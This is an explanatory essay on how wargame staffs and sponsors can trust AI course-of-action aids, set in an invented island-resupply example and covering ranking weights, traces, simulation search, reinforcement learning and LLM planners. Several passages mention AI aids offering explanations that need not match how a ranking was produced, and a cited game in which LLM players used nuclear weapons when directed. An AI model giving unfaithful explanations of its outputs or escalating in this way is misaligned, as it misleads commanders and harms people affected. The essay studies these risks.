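# Trusting AI course-of-action analysis in wargames when its recommendations cannot be fully explained

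## Courses of action, wargames and the place of an AI aid

A course of action (COA) is one distinct way of carrying out a military mission, described in enough detail for planners to test it and compare it with others. A military staff normally draws up several COAs and tests each against the enemy's likely responses to find its strengths, drawbacks and risks. Planners call this step COA analysis. It usually takes the form of a wargame, a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. The staff then takes the results to a commander, who chooses a COA.

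Defence researchers now build AI systems that propose, test or rank courses of action (COAs) for wargame participants. Such a system, called a COA aid here, often cannot show how it arrived at its ranking, and the explanation it gives may not match how it actually produced the result. The people who commission, run and play wargames have to decide how much to rely on it.

### What counts as a course of action

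In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a course of action describes how specific forces will act, in what sequence and in which area. Planning teams first sketch tentative versions. NATO encourages them to be imaginative at this stage so they can find feasible plans that the enemy will struggle to predict.

Consider an invented case. Blue, the friendly side, has a garrison of 600 on an island under partial blockade. Red's patrol ships and aircraft cover the western and southern approaches; the northern approach is open, though Red watches it. The garrison's stores will last 18 days, and Blue must land 400 tonnes of food, fuel and ammunition before they run out. It has three cargo ships, two frigates, a flotilla of small fast craft and six transport aircraft. The staff has worked out three options:

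- a convoy, in which all three cargo ships sail together through the northern approach with both frigates as escort;
- night runs, in which the fast craft carry in 40 tonnes a night for ten nights;
- an airlift, in which the six aircraft bring in about 72 tonnes a day for six days, using the island's only runway.

A staff checks that a course of action is viable before spending time on it. NATO lists five tests for this. Planners must repair or reject any course of action that fails one, and a rejected one never reaches the commander. NATO calls one of the tests "exclusivity", while other doctrine, such as the Sri Lanka Navy's, calls it "distinguishability". NATO also adds conformity with allied doctrine to the test of completeness.

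| Test | Question the planners ask | An island option that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance? | A feint that draws Red's patrols south but lands no stores |
| Feasible | Is it possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available? | A lift by heavy helicopters that arrive in three weeks |
| Acceptable | Are the likely gains worth the losses, expense and wider effects? | Forcing the western approach by day, at the probable cost of both frigates |
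| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the others for its advantages and disadvantages to show? | The same convoy, sailing two hours later |
| Complete | Does it answer who, what, when, where, why and, in outline, how? | "Resupply by air", with no aircraft named and no dates |

These tests only admit or exclude options, so the commander needs separate criteria to rank those that pass. In a teaching exercise from Marine Corps University, the commander announces these criteria before the wargame begins: the tempo each option generates, its risk, whether logistics can support it, political considerations, how well it deals with the enemy's main sources of strength, and likely friendly casualties. A ranking means little without such criteria. If an aid scores the island options by tonnes landed but the commander cares most about casualties, the aid's top option may not be the best one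 for the commander's purposes.

### One cycle of play

A wargame moves in cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. According to NATO, the staff should ideally play each of its own courses of action against two enemy ones, the most likely and the most dangerous. Blue acts first in each cycle, but starts from a situation in which the enemy holds the initiative. On the island, Red has already closed two approaches.

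Suppose the staff is gaming the convoy. Blue's action is to send the cargo ships north from port with both frigates on day four. The officer playing Red reacts by sending two patrol ships to the northern approach and announcing that Red has mined the channel, which may be a bluff. For their counteraction, Blue's players hold the cargo ships outside the channel, send one frigate ahead and ask for a minehunter, which their plan did not include.

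Play then stops for what NATO calls the cognition phase. Liaison officers and specialists comment on the move, and assessment staff report which of the intended effects Blue achieved. A referee determines the conclusions, the teams' scribes revise the record, and the wargaming director closes the cycle. This is adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves by rules, a model or judgement. Here the referee rules that two cargo ships get through three days late and the third turns back damaged, so Blue has landed roughly 270 of the 400 tonnes. The next cycle starts from that position.

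The staff has learned since the morning that the convoy plan needs a minehunter, a decision point and a branch. The decision point is the hour by which the commander must decide whether to wait or turn the ships round. The branch is a prepared alternative, which might be two days of airlift for the missing 130 tonnes. Some staffs keep the record as a "sketch note", a format from the American planning manual FM 5-0. The U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success* describes the note as setting down the critical event, the enemy reaction and the friendly response required, with units placed in time and space.

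The staff has no proof that the convoy works or fails, because the outcome depends on one Red player's choice and one referee's ruling. NATO states that wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate a COA"; they are data points about risk and opportunity. It also cautions that the mathematical models and simulations used in support simplify reality, and that the trends they indicate depend on the quality of the input figures. An aid's ranking deserves no more weight than these results merely because it comes from more runs.

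After the comparison, the commander may accept an option, change it, merge it with another or order a new one. NATO expects the commander to explain the choice, including the risks accepted. The commander still has that duty when adopting an AI aid's first recommendation.

### Planning games, analytic games and educational games

The same island could appear in three different exercises. A writer for CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, sorts defence wargames by whom they serve. Educational games, and the closely related experiential ones, serve the player. Their main output, and usually their only one, is an officer who has learned how a new weapon works in use or has experienced fighting an unfamiliar threat. Analytic games produce findings and recommendations for a sponsor, the person or body that commissions the game and will use its results. The writer counts the planning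 wargame, which a staff plays during COA analysis, as an analytic game with one specific task.

Planning games still deserve separate treatment because their circumstances are so different. The commander who will carry out the plan is in effect the sponsor, and many of the players wrote the options they are testing. The game has to produce a refined set of courses of action, ready for comparison, before the operation begins.

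An analytic game outside the planning process has more roles. The sponsor, such as a navy headquarters, might ask whether Blue should buy more minehunters. A designer turns that question into a scenario, roles and rules. Players make the decisions for Blue and Red, an adjudicator settles the results, and an analyst works out what answer the play supports. In a planning game, the wargaming coordinator and director do much of the designer's work, the referee adjudicates, and scribes and assessment staff do the analyst's work. In a classroom, one instructor may design the game, adjudicate it and lead the discussion afterwards.

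A COA aid has a different effect in each setting. A hard-pressed planning staff may welcome ten extra options. In the sponsor's game, the same ten options can steer the players, so a finding about minehunters partly reflects the aid's influence. Students who came to practise devising options lose that practice if the aid devises them, however good its suggestions are.

Automation can also play other roles in a game. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2022) identified three applications in *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study. In a table-top game, software could adjudicate or play Red. For operational planners, it could generate and evaluate courses of action without real-time pressure. For crews in combat, it could recommend tactical moves as events unfold. The planners' application is the clearest example of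 a COA aid. Combat recommendations raise separate problems because crews cannot pause events to question them.

### Why staffs want an aid

*AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020), which presents a prototype COA aid for US Army staffs, makes the case for such aids by describing COA analysis as manual and subjective. As a result, many assumptions go untested and the staff may consider very few alternatives, so the final plan can miss opportunities or overlook risks. Operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace make the analysis harder because staffs have more units to coordinate and less time to do it.

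Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, make the same complaint and add that staffs are short of time. They quote an Army colonel who wrote in 2019 that the process worked much as it had 30 years earlier. For their project, an AI recommender for the Army, they interviewed six instructors at Army leadership schools, all experts on COA wargaming, in three two-hour sessions. One theme was the difficulty of picturing several enemy courses of action at once and seeing what choices the enemy has. They concluded that an aid should help staffs visualise actions, reactions and counteractions over time, which is a more modest job than choosing the best course of action.

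Both accounts come from people building an aid, and six interviews are a small sample. *War-Gaming*, by Captain Schuler, a US Army officer who was not describing a product, offers some independent support. Schuler calls COA analysis the least understood step of the Army's decision process and reports that units seldom exercise it. But this is at least as much a reason for training as for software. A staff that has rarely wargamed by hand is also less able to notice when an aid has wargamed badly.

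The shortage of time is easier to accept because it follows from arithmetic. Three options against two enemy courses of action make six games. At two hours each, the island staff needs 12 hours to play them. The aid then offers ten ranked options within the hour. Three resemble the staff's own, and the top-ranked option is a decoy plan in which one empty cargo ship sails north under escort to draw Red's patrols while the fast craft and the aircraft bring in the stores. Playing all ten against both enemy courses of action would take 40 hours, so the staff will play two or three and take the aid's testing of the rest largely on trust.

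A longer list does not guarantee more choice, either. Four of the ten courses of action might be the same airlift with different take-off times, which NATO's exclusivity test would count as one. The list also does not show which options the aid dropped before anyone saw it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour. With a COA aid, it is whether people accept, change or reject a recommendation.

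Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to actions, with factors such as workload, self-confidence and shortage of time intervening along the way. The island staff may trust the aid but ignore the decoy plan because nobody has an hour to develop it, or adopt the plan despite private misgivings because the briefing is at six. A facilitator therefore cannot tell whether the staff trusted a recommendation just from seeing that they accepted it. Dominguez and colleagues propose using questionnaires to measure belief in the system's advice, and measuring reliance separately by recording how often and how accurately people accept that advice.

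Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Both have caused harm, so more trust is not an improvement in itself. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The corresponding errors with a COA aid are accepting wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejecting right ones (under-reliance).

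Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability at each task. Lee and See add the idea of specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function of the system. An aid might be excellent at planning loading schedules for the fast craft but poor at judging whether Red would fire on a supply ship, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong for at least one of these tasks. To calibrate their trust, users need some evidence of how reliable the aid is at each task.

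People often hope to get that evidence by looking inside the system, but the terms transparency, explanation and trace are easily confused. Transparency is how much people can inspect the system's data, rules, simulation and scoring weights. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the system produced an output. A trace is the stored record of what the system did, including its inputs, software versions, generated options, scores and simulation runs.

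In the island example, the staff has some transparency if it can open the simulation and read the speed assigned to Red's patrol ships. It has an explanation if the aid displays the sentence "The decoy plan ranks first because it avoids Red's patrols." That explanation is faithful only if avoiding the patrols really determined the rank. The sentence would be just as plausible if something else had determined it, such as an error that let the transport aircraft fly without refuelling. The trace would include the runs in which the aircraft did so, and any options the aid discarded as it narrowed its list to ten, but only if someone had set the system to keep them.

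## What sponsors and players need to know about an output

Suppose Blue's players adopt the decoy plan because the aid ranked it first, and the plan works in the game. The sponsor can report that result, but to learn anything from it about supplying a blockaded island, the sponsor also has to know why the aid ranked the plan first and why the players adopted it.

### The argument for reasons

The case for asking an aid for reasons as well as recommendations has three premises and a conclusion:

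1. The product of a wargame is an understanding of decisions.
2. Understanding a decision includes knowing why the players made it.
3. If players adopt an option because an aid recommended it, and nobody knows what produced the recommendation, part of the "why" is missing.
4. Any finding that depends on that decision therefore has a gap in it.

Wargamers widely accept that a game's product is an understanding of decisions. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many American officials mistake wargames for computer simulations, although the US joint planning manual defines them by the decisions people make. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) attribute a game's success to something less tangible than its facts or models, and argue that a good game leaves its participants better able to make real decisions. AI enthusiasts take a similar view. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming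 Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concedes that games cannot predict the future but values them for exposing trade-offs and letting people analyse decision-making. This view fits planning games less well, because the commander wants a usable plan. But the island staff gained a minehunter, a decision point and a branch from gaming the convoy, and they can give a reason for each.

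In *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) of the University of Lancashire explain why a finding should include the players' reasons. They treat a wargame as a thought experiment in which players use what they know to build a mental model of the situation, then decide from that model. The game's outputs are the players' decisions and the insight those decisions give into their thinking. On this account, the validity of the insight depends less on whether a decision succeeded than on how faithfully the decision reflects the player's model. Success is a poor guide because dice often help settle the result, so a sound decision can fail. The decision alone doesn't reveal the thinking either, because two players can reach the same decision for different reasons.

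On the island, for example, two Blue commanders in separate games might both send the convoy north. One thinks Red's minefield is a bluff. The other thinks the mines are real but judges that if one ship is lost, the garrison can hold out on the cargo of the other two. If intelligence later confirms the minefield, the first commander would turn back and the second would still sail. If the log records only "Blue sent the convoy", the two games appear to have produced the same finding.

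Ellison and Shepherd were writing about human reasoning, so applying their point to an aid extends it. If a player says "I chose the decoy plan because the aid ranked it first", the account may be honest, but the sponsor cannot apply that reason to another island or another month, because nobody knows whether the ranking depended on Red's patrol pattern, the weather or the aircraft that never refuelled. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* describes the same problem with the computer wargames that displaced manual ones in the 1990s. Players often could not see how the computer had arrived at its results, so they could not learn from them, while senior leaders wanted an "electronic oracle" to pass or fail their plans.

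The argument does not show that an unexplained option is bad. It is also much weaker when players have their own reasons for choosing the option. If Blue's players analyze the decoy plan and adopt it because it keeps the loaded ships out of danger, the analyst can record that reason, and how the aid came up with the plan matters much less.

Knack and Powell (2023) anticipated some of these problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming*, a review funded by the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and written for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They list over-trust and the difficulty of establishing causality among the technical challenges, and reduced decision-making pressure on players among the policy and ethical ones. This reduced pressure matters here because a player who can hand a hard choice to a machine may do less of the thinking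 that the game exists to observe. One of their four main recommendations was research into how wargames produce knowledge, so that AI tools would support the validity of a game's outputs and not add to the uncertainty.

Ellison and Shepherd wrote their paper in response to that recommendation. They see the most promise for AI in preparing a game and analysing it afterwards. For instance, simulation could map the decisions open to players and give analysts a benchmark for the ones they made. They argue that AI can play only a supporting role as long as the purpose is to assess or improve human decision-making.

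### Whether tested performance is enough

A serious objection to this is that people rely every day on things they cannot explain. Few phone users know how their phone works. Armies value commanders who see the right move immediately, without asking them to explain how. A staff might reasonably rely on an AI aid in the same way if its recommendations turn out well often enough.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) report a case that supports the objection. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the equipment. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. This helped restore the regiments' confidence, and they did not need to know how the machine worked. Balis and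 O'Neill think that rigorous testing may likewise be enough to justify deploying an advanced AI system whose reasoning people cannot follow. They are also wary of explanations, which they call "a story about a decision", because a compelling story can be untrue. Insisting on explainability also keeps armed forces from using some of the more powerful systems.

Balis and O'Neill's wider scheme has five "trust points": the purpose for which people use the AI, the data it takes in, the way it processes the data, its outputs, and the organisation around it. An explanation mainly supports trust in the processing, and they advise armed forces not to rely too heavily on that point as systems grow more capable. But they also say the five multiply, so zero trust in one means zero trust overall. By that rule, clean data and a well-run headquarters cannot make up for a process the staff has no confidence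 in, so testing would have to give them some.

The usual reply is that we can test whether a parachute opens, but a course of action seldom has a known right answer to test against. Balis and O'Neill themselves provide much of the evidence for this reply. In finance, constant trading shows whether an AI system's decisions were good. Armed forces fight rarely and wait longer to see the effect of a decision, by which time many other causes have intervened. Exercises help, but they only approximate war.

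Games are an uncertain measure too. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) warned that they can produce "valid-looking garbage" as well as valid knowledge. Rubel wrote that there were no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game was flawed, and that organisational politics too often determined whether people called a prominent game a success. The problem appears to persist twenty years later. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published by War on the Rocks, reviewed games that claim to work like scientific experiments and found that most had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for error and bias, or run enough control games for comparison.

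But the reply holds for only part of an aid's work, because some of that work has right answers. Worman and Rooney (2025), of the RAND Corporation, think AI can help where there are clear measures of effectiveness and people can cross-check the results. Where AI replaces human judgement, for instance by impersonating an enemy decision-maker, they fear "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". Balis and O'Neill similarly distinguish the position of forces, which a staff can often verify, from an adversary's intentions, which it cannot. On the island, a loadmaster can check whether six aircraft can land 72 tonnes a day on one runway. If the aid has a long record of getting such sums right, the staff doesn't need an explanation of how it does them, but no comparable record exists for predicting whether Red would fire on a supply ship.

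When there is no right answer to check against, a staff cannot use the outcome to confirm a reason such as "Red will not risk firing on a supply ship" any more easily than it can confirm a ranking. But an officer can dispute a stated reason before the commander acts on it. The intelligence officer, for example, may know that Red fired on a tanker last spring. A rank of first out of ten, given without reasons, leaves that officer nothing to dispute. Expert intuition is easier to question than a bare rank, since colleagues can ask an experienced captain what she noticed and will often know how her earlier hunches turned out. So measured performance can stand in for reasons on tasks where results can be checked. On matters such as enemy intent, a staff needs reasons it can challenge, and these help only if they are the real reasons for the recommendation.

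### Suggesting, ranking and contributing to findings

How much anyone needs to know also depends on what the aid does in the game. If it only suggests an idea, which is its lightest use, the staff can judge the decoy plan as it would a lieutenant's proposal, by checking whether it is viable and playing it against Red. If the plan survives, the staff has no reason to mark it down for coming from the aid. To test the plan, the staff needs it in full, including the ships, the timings and the point at which the escort turns back. The analyst should also know that the plan came from the aid, so that nobody later reports it as the unprompted idea of Blue's officers.

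Ranking requires more disclosure, because a rank has no merits of its own to inspect. It combines criteria, weights and assumptions, and a change in any of them can reverse it. Suppose the aid scores two of the island options out of ten for delivery and for safety. The convoy gets 9 for delivery and 4 for safety, and the night runs get 7 and 8. If *w* is the weight on delivery and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, the totals are:

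- convoy: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*
- night runs: 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − *w*

The convoy scores higher than the night runs only if 4 + 5*w* is greater than 8 − *w*, so the weight *w* must be above two-thirds. At a weight of 0.7, the convoy scores 7.5 and the night runs score 7.3, but at 0.5 the scores are 6.5 and 7.5. A commander who cares equally about cargo and crews should prefer the night runs, but cannot learn this from a screen that shows only "1. Convoy".

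An AI system may even choose the criteria itself. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes an exercise in which adjudicators gave a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to produce text, both sides' plans and asked it to recommend an outcome. They deliberately set no criteria in the first trial. The model compared the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined operations across land, sea, air and other domains, and how they used alliances. These criteria happened to resemble what the college teaches, but a staff would have had to check them to know whether they matched its own. The article suggests that faculty could specify the criteria in future.

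Assumptions about objectives can matter as much as criteria. In a game described in *War on the Rocks*, AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. Each version was run only a few times, so *War on the Rocks* presents this as a hypothesis about where escalation comes from. Sponsors and players still have reason to ask what goal an aid has assigned to Red before accepting its estimate of how Red will respond.

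When the aid's output becomes part of the findings, it has to meet the strictest requirement, which is reproducibility. Suppose the sponsor's report states that the decoy plan landed all 400 tonnes in 70 of 100 simulated runs. Another analyst should be able to use the same inputs, software version and settings and get the same figure, or one within the expected spread if the simulation involves chance. The players' decisions cannot meet this standard because, as Ellison and Shepherd point out, the same person may decide differently in an identical situation. That is a reason to keep the two kinds of evidence separate in the report. A reproducible figure can still be wrong. If the transport aircraft fly without refuelling in the original runs, they will do so again in the repeat, but an analyst who can repeat the runs has a chance of finding the error.

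In Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days, the US Naval War College kept AI findings separate from those of human analysts, and then compared the two sets. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how analysts loaded game data into an AI system called MAGE, which helped to identify key findings while play continued. Comparing the two sets can expose something that either side missed, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks because both draw on the same game. Compton and colleagues also report that such tools can struggle to recognise which individual player decisions matter operationally, and a sponsor most needs to hear about those decisions.

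Mixing the two kinds of evidence is also the danger behind a fear that Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reported in 2026. William Marcellino, known for his work on AI at RAND, fears that people are losing sight of the difference between wargaming and modelling as AI enters wargames. A wargame shows what people decide, whereas a model computes what follows from its assumptions. If the aid proposes Blue's move, predicts Red's reply and scores the result while the players accept its output without question, the exercise has become mostly a model, even though officers attended it.

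Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games with LLMs as players yield data about LLMs, not about human behaviour in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help both human players and simulated agents understand how an adversary might see things. One tool can help both, as long as the report states which results came from people and which from software.

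The table sets out what each role needs in the island game.

| Role | The aid suggests the decoy plan | The aid ranks ten options | The aid's results enter the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A statement that the plan came from the aid | Confirmation that the weights match the commander's priorities, such as casualties over tonnage | A list of the conclusions that rest on the aid, and the result of a repeat run |
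| Player | Ships, routes, timings and the point at which the escort turns back | Criteria, weights and assumed Red behaviour, before choosing | A chance to correct the record of why Blue chose the plan |
| Adjudicator | Enough detail to apply the same rules as to a human plan | The aid's assumptions about mines and patrols, so as not to mistake them for independent evidence | A record that keeps the referee's ruling apart from the aid's prediction |
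| Analyst | The time at which players first saw the plan | The ranking as players saw it, and the reasons they gave for following or ignoring it | Inputs, software version, settings and the results of every run |

### What defence policy requires

NATO, Britain and the United States have each adopted a principle on understanding military AI, though none is specific to wargames. NATO's AI strategy, which the allies agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024, includes "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use, and calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for reviewing them. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, governs how defence bodies put the policy into practice. Traceability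 is one of five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. It means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit.

The word "appropriate" leaves much to local judgement. None of these principles specifies whether the island staff must see the weights behind a ranking or how long a contractor must keep the simulation runs.

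American priorities moved towards speed in 2026. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military, praises the department's 2026 AI Strategy for "prioritizing speed" and accelerating experimentation. It also proposes that every major wargame using AI should compare staffs with AI agents and staffs without them. Such trials would produce some of the performance evidence that the objection to reasons relies on, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a better plan. A push for speed does not in itself cancel the 2020 principles, but an American sponsor should ask which of them still bind the programme. In any of these countries, a sponsor who may want to repeat the aid's 100 runs a year later should write that into the contract before the game, because the supplier may have replaced the software by then.

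## How COA aids generate, test and rank options

The records a supplier can provide after a game depend on how its aid works. Software that tries hundreds of plans in a simulation can save a score for each one, while a language model that writes one plan in a single reply has no such list. Published systems follow five main designs, and some products combine them.

### Searching with a simulation

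The first design starts from a plan that people have already written. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* describes a prototype in which the staff enters initial courses of action for its own side and the enemy. The software changes the friendly plan, runs the new version in a combat simulation called DAVINCI, evaluates the result and repeats. It recommends the improvements it finds to the commander and staff. Because each simulation run takes time, the designers let the software try only changes relevant under military doctrine.

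In the island example, the staff might enter the convoy plan into the software. The software could then vary it by moving the sailing date from day four to day six, sending one frigate ahead or shifting some of the stores to the fast craft. If its rules treat an empty cargo ship as a waste of shipping, it will never generate a plan that uses one as a decoy. Simulation runs would not reveal this omission, because the rules apply before any run begins.

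To choose between versions, a search normally reduces the results of each simulation to one number. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is a result, such as tonnes landed, and each *w* is the weight on that result. The earlier comparison of the convoy and the night runs used marks out of ten, but a search can also work directly with the simulation's figures:

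score = tonnes landed − *c* × vessels lost

The weight *c* is the number of tonnes Blue would give up to save one vessel. Suppose the convoy lands 360 tonnes and loses 1.2 vessels on average, while the night runs land 320 tonnes and lose 0.4.

| Weight *c* | Convoy: 360 − 1.2*c* | Night runs: 320 − 0.4*c* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 324 | 308 | Convoy |
| 50 | 300 | 300 | Tie |
| 80 | 264 | 288 | Night runs |

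In a search, the weight also affects which plans the software creates. Suppose the software keeps only the best plan after each round and builds the next versions from it. With *c* at 30, it drops the night runs at once and then only varies the convoy. With *c* at 80, it keeps the night runs, and a few changes later it may reach the decoy plan, which also relies on the fast craft. A commander who raises *c* after the first search can re-rank the surviving plans, but the decoy plan won't be among them, so the staff would have to run the search again.

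*Genetic Algorithms for Wargame Operational Planning* (Pav, Jamieson and Haywood, 2023) gives a full account of how KILLCHAIN, a program that the US Air Force used in a large wargame in February 2023, assigns aircraft and weapons to a prioritised list of targets. KILLCHAIN is a genetic algorithm, so it works on a whole population of plans at once. It creates the first plans at random, within limits such as range, fuel and weapon stocks. In each generation, it scores all the plans, removes the lowest scorers, merges pairs of the survivors into new plans and adds a few new random ones. It returns only the best plan at the end. In one example, the user tells it to remove 10% of a population of 100 in each generation, which would discard 200 plans over 20 generations.

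The Air Force's target list gave an order of priority but no values, so the developers had to invent the weights. They assumed that destroying a higher-priority target is always better and gave each target twice the weight of the next. With four targets, the weights are 16, 8, 4 and 2. A plan that destroys only the first target scores 16 and beats a plan that destroys the other three, which scores 14. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, which also fit the priority list, the second plan would win by 6 to 4.

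Pav and colleagues checked their scores by simulating the individual strikes in a sample of plans, 1,000 times for each plan. Plans with higher scores also did better in the simulation, although the simulated scores were noticeably lower, probably because the original formula left out the chance that a heavily attacked target survives. But they scored the simulated results with the same weights, so the test gives some evidence about the damage estimates but none about the priorities. They acknowledge that the top plan is "not necessarily best in practice". For example, it may be wiser to destroy defences on the edge of enemy territory before attacking a more important target deep inside.

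A high rank also means only that a plan was among the best found in the time available. With 200 targets, KILLCHAIN needed about an hour to create its first 40 plans and had another hour to improve them. With 500 targets, it needed four hours to create the first 40 and then completed only two generations in the hour allowed for improvement. The developers concluded that the larger problem was beyond its useful range. A planner who sees only the winning plan cannot tell which kind of search produced it.

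This design can leave the best trace of the five designs. Each plan is a list of settings with a score, so a team can store every version, the simulation results behind it and the round in which the software dropped it. But the method does not require this, and a program short of storage can overwrite the rejected plans without affecting its answer. Even a complete trace cannot show what the search rules excluded, or whether the simulated enemy resembles a real one.

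### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error in a simulation and receives a numerical reward when its actions produce good results. The state is the situation at a given moment, an action is something a unit can do next, and the policy is the rule the system learns for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the system earns more reward over a whole game.

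Chance, Pender and colleagues at Frazer-Nash, a British engineering consultancy, applied this method to the enemy side in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. They built their tool for a project of Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It is meant to show a Blue commander how Red might respond to a Blue plan, including ways the staff has not thought of.

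In one scenario, Red defends a stretch of coast with a frigate, artillery and six F-35C aircraft, while Blue's frigate and two tank groups attack according to a fixed plan. The developers defined the problem as follows:

- State: for every other unit, its distance, relative position, identity and side.
- Actions: move 2 km north, south, east or west, or attack.
- Reward: 0.5 for a move, 5 for an attack and, for a win, 100 plus one point for each of the 10,800 time steps still unused. Straying out of the area costs 10.

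A win after 3,000 steps therefore earns 7,900 points, so the reward strongly favours winning quickly. The developers also tested a "curiosity" reward, which encourages the system to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it predicted badly. Agents trained on both rewards won about 85% of 500 evaluation games and outperformed agents trained on either alone.

In a second scenario, Red aircraft had to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. After 17,587 training games, the Red agent won 91% of its evaluation games, against 27% for a user's plan. This gap is less impressive than it looks because the 27% comes from one human plan, and nobody reports how much time or skill went into it. Chance and colleagues also list generalising the tool as future work, so the win rates apply only to these two scenarios.

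They also warn that a real Red commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable. The reward table suggests why. In the bridge scenario, Red gained points for destroying Blue units and for destroying all the Blue armour, and lost a few points as time passed. Units had to survive to the end to share the victory bonus, but losing an aircraft carried no separate penalty, whereas a real commander has to answer for lost crews.

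The same problem would arise on the island. Suppose a supplier trains a Red agent by rewarding it for each cargo ship it sinks, without penalizing it for provoking a wider war. If the aid then reports that Red fires on supply ships in 95 of 100 games, that result mostly reflects how the agent was rewarded.

The trace consists of the trained policy, the record of rewards during training, and the games themselves. Chance and colleagues built a tool for replaying games and a map of where units spent their time. On the map, Red fighters gathered in the south-west, where they destroyed a Blue aircraft sent to attack Red's satellite ground station. The developers inferred that the agent had learned to protect the station because the satellite showed Red where Blue's units were. This inference is sensible, but the system stored no statement of that reason. The policy is a neural network, a large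 set of numbers that together turn a state into an action.

Training gradually makes the policy less likely to take actions that earned little reward, but the policy does not contain a list of complete plans that it considered and rejected. Its old behaviour is lost unless someone saves earlier copies of the policy. A team can also record the probability of each possible action at an important moment. If a Red patrol ship had a 52% probability of turning north and a 45% probability of holding its position, the replay of a single game would not show that the two actions were almost equally likely.

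### Language models that write plans

A language model needs no training battles for each new scenario. The best-documented example is COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. It works in a loop:

1. The staff supplies the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all friendly and enemy units. Some versions also accept a map image.
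2. The program adds standing instructions and short excerpts from doctrine, which name the main forms of attack and defence.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, an overview and one command for each friendly unit.
4. A person reads the plan and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites it.
5. After approval, the program plays the plan several times in the simulation and reports the results.

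The standing instructions require the model to explain in the overview why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The model therefore writes its justification along with the plan, before the simulation has produced any result. In the tests, each request was for a single course of action, so the reply contained no other plan to distinguish it from.

The test mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The score added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then destroyed earned a net 10 points. The enemy followed a script, with most of its units in fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft on a fixed patrol.

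Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier RL systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other systems. The developers suggest this is because it gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert and the RL systems could issue new commands throughout the game.

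The results support a narrower claim than "nearly as good as an expert". Each average rests on five plans, and running each plan ten times adds little because the game is mostly deterministic. The human feedback consisted of two instructions the researchers fixed in advance. One told both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy aviation unit, and the other sent most of the remaining force against the enemy artillery. Such specific advice would improve many plans, so part of the gain comes from the people who wrote it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT and warns against relying too much on quantitative measures. The warning is fair for this score, since a commander might well refuse to trade units one for one.

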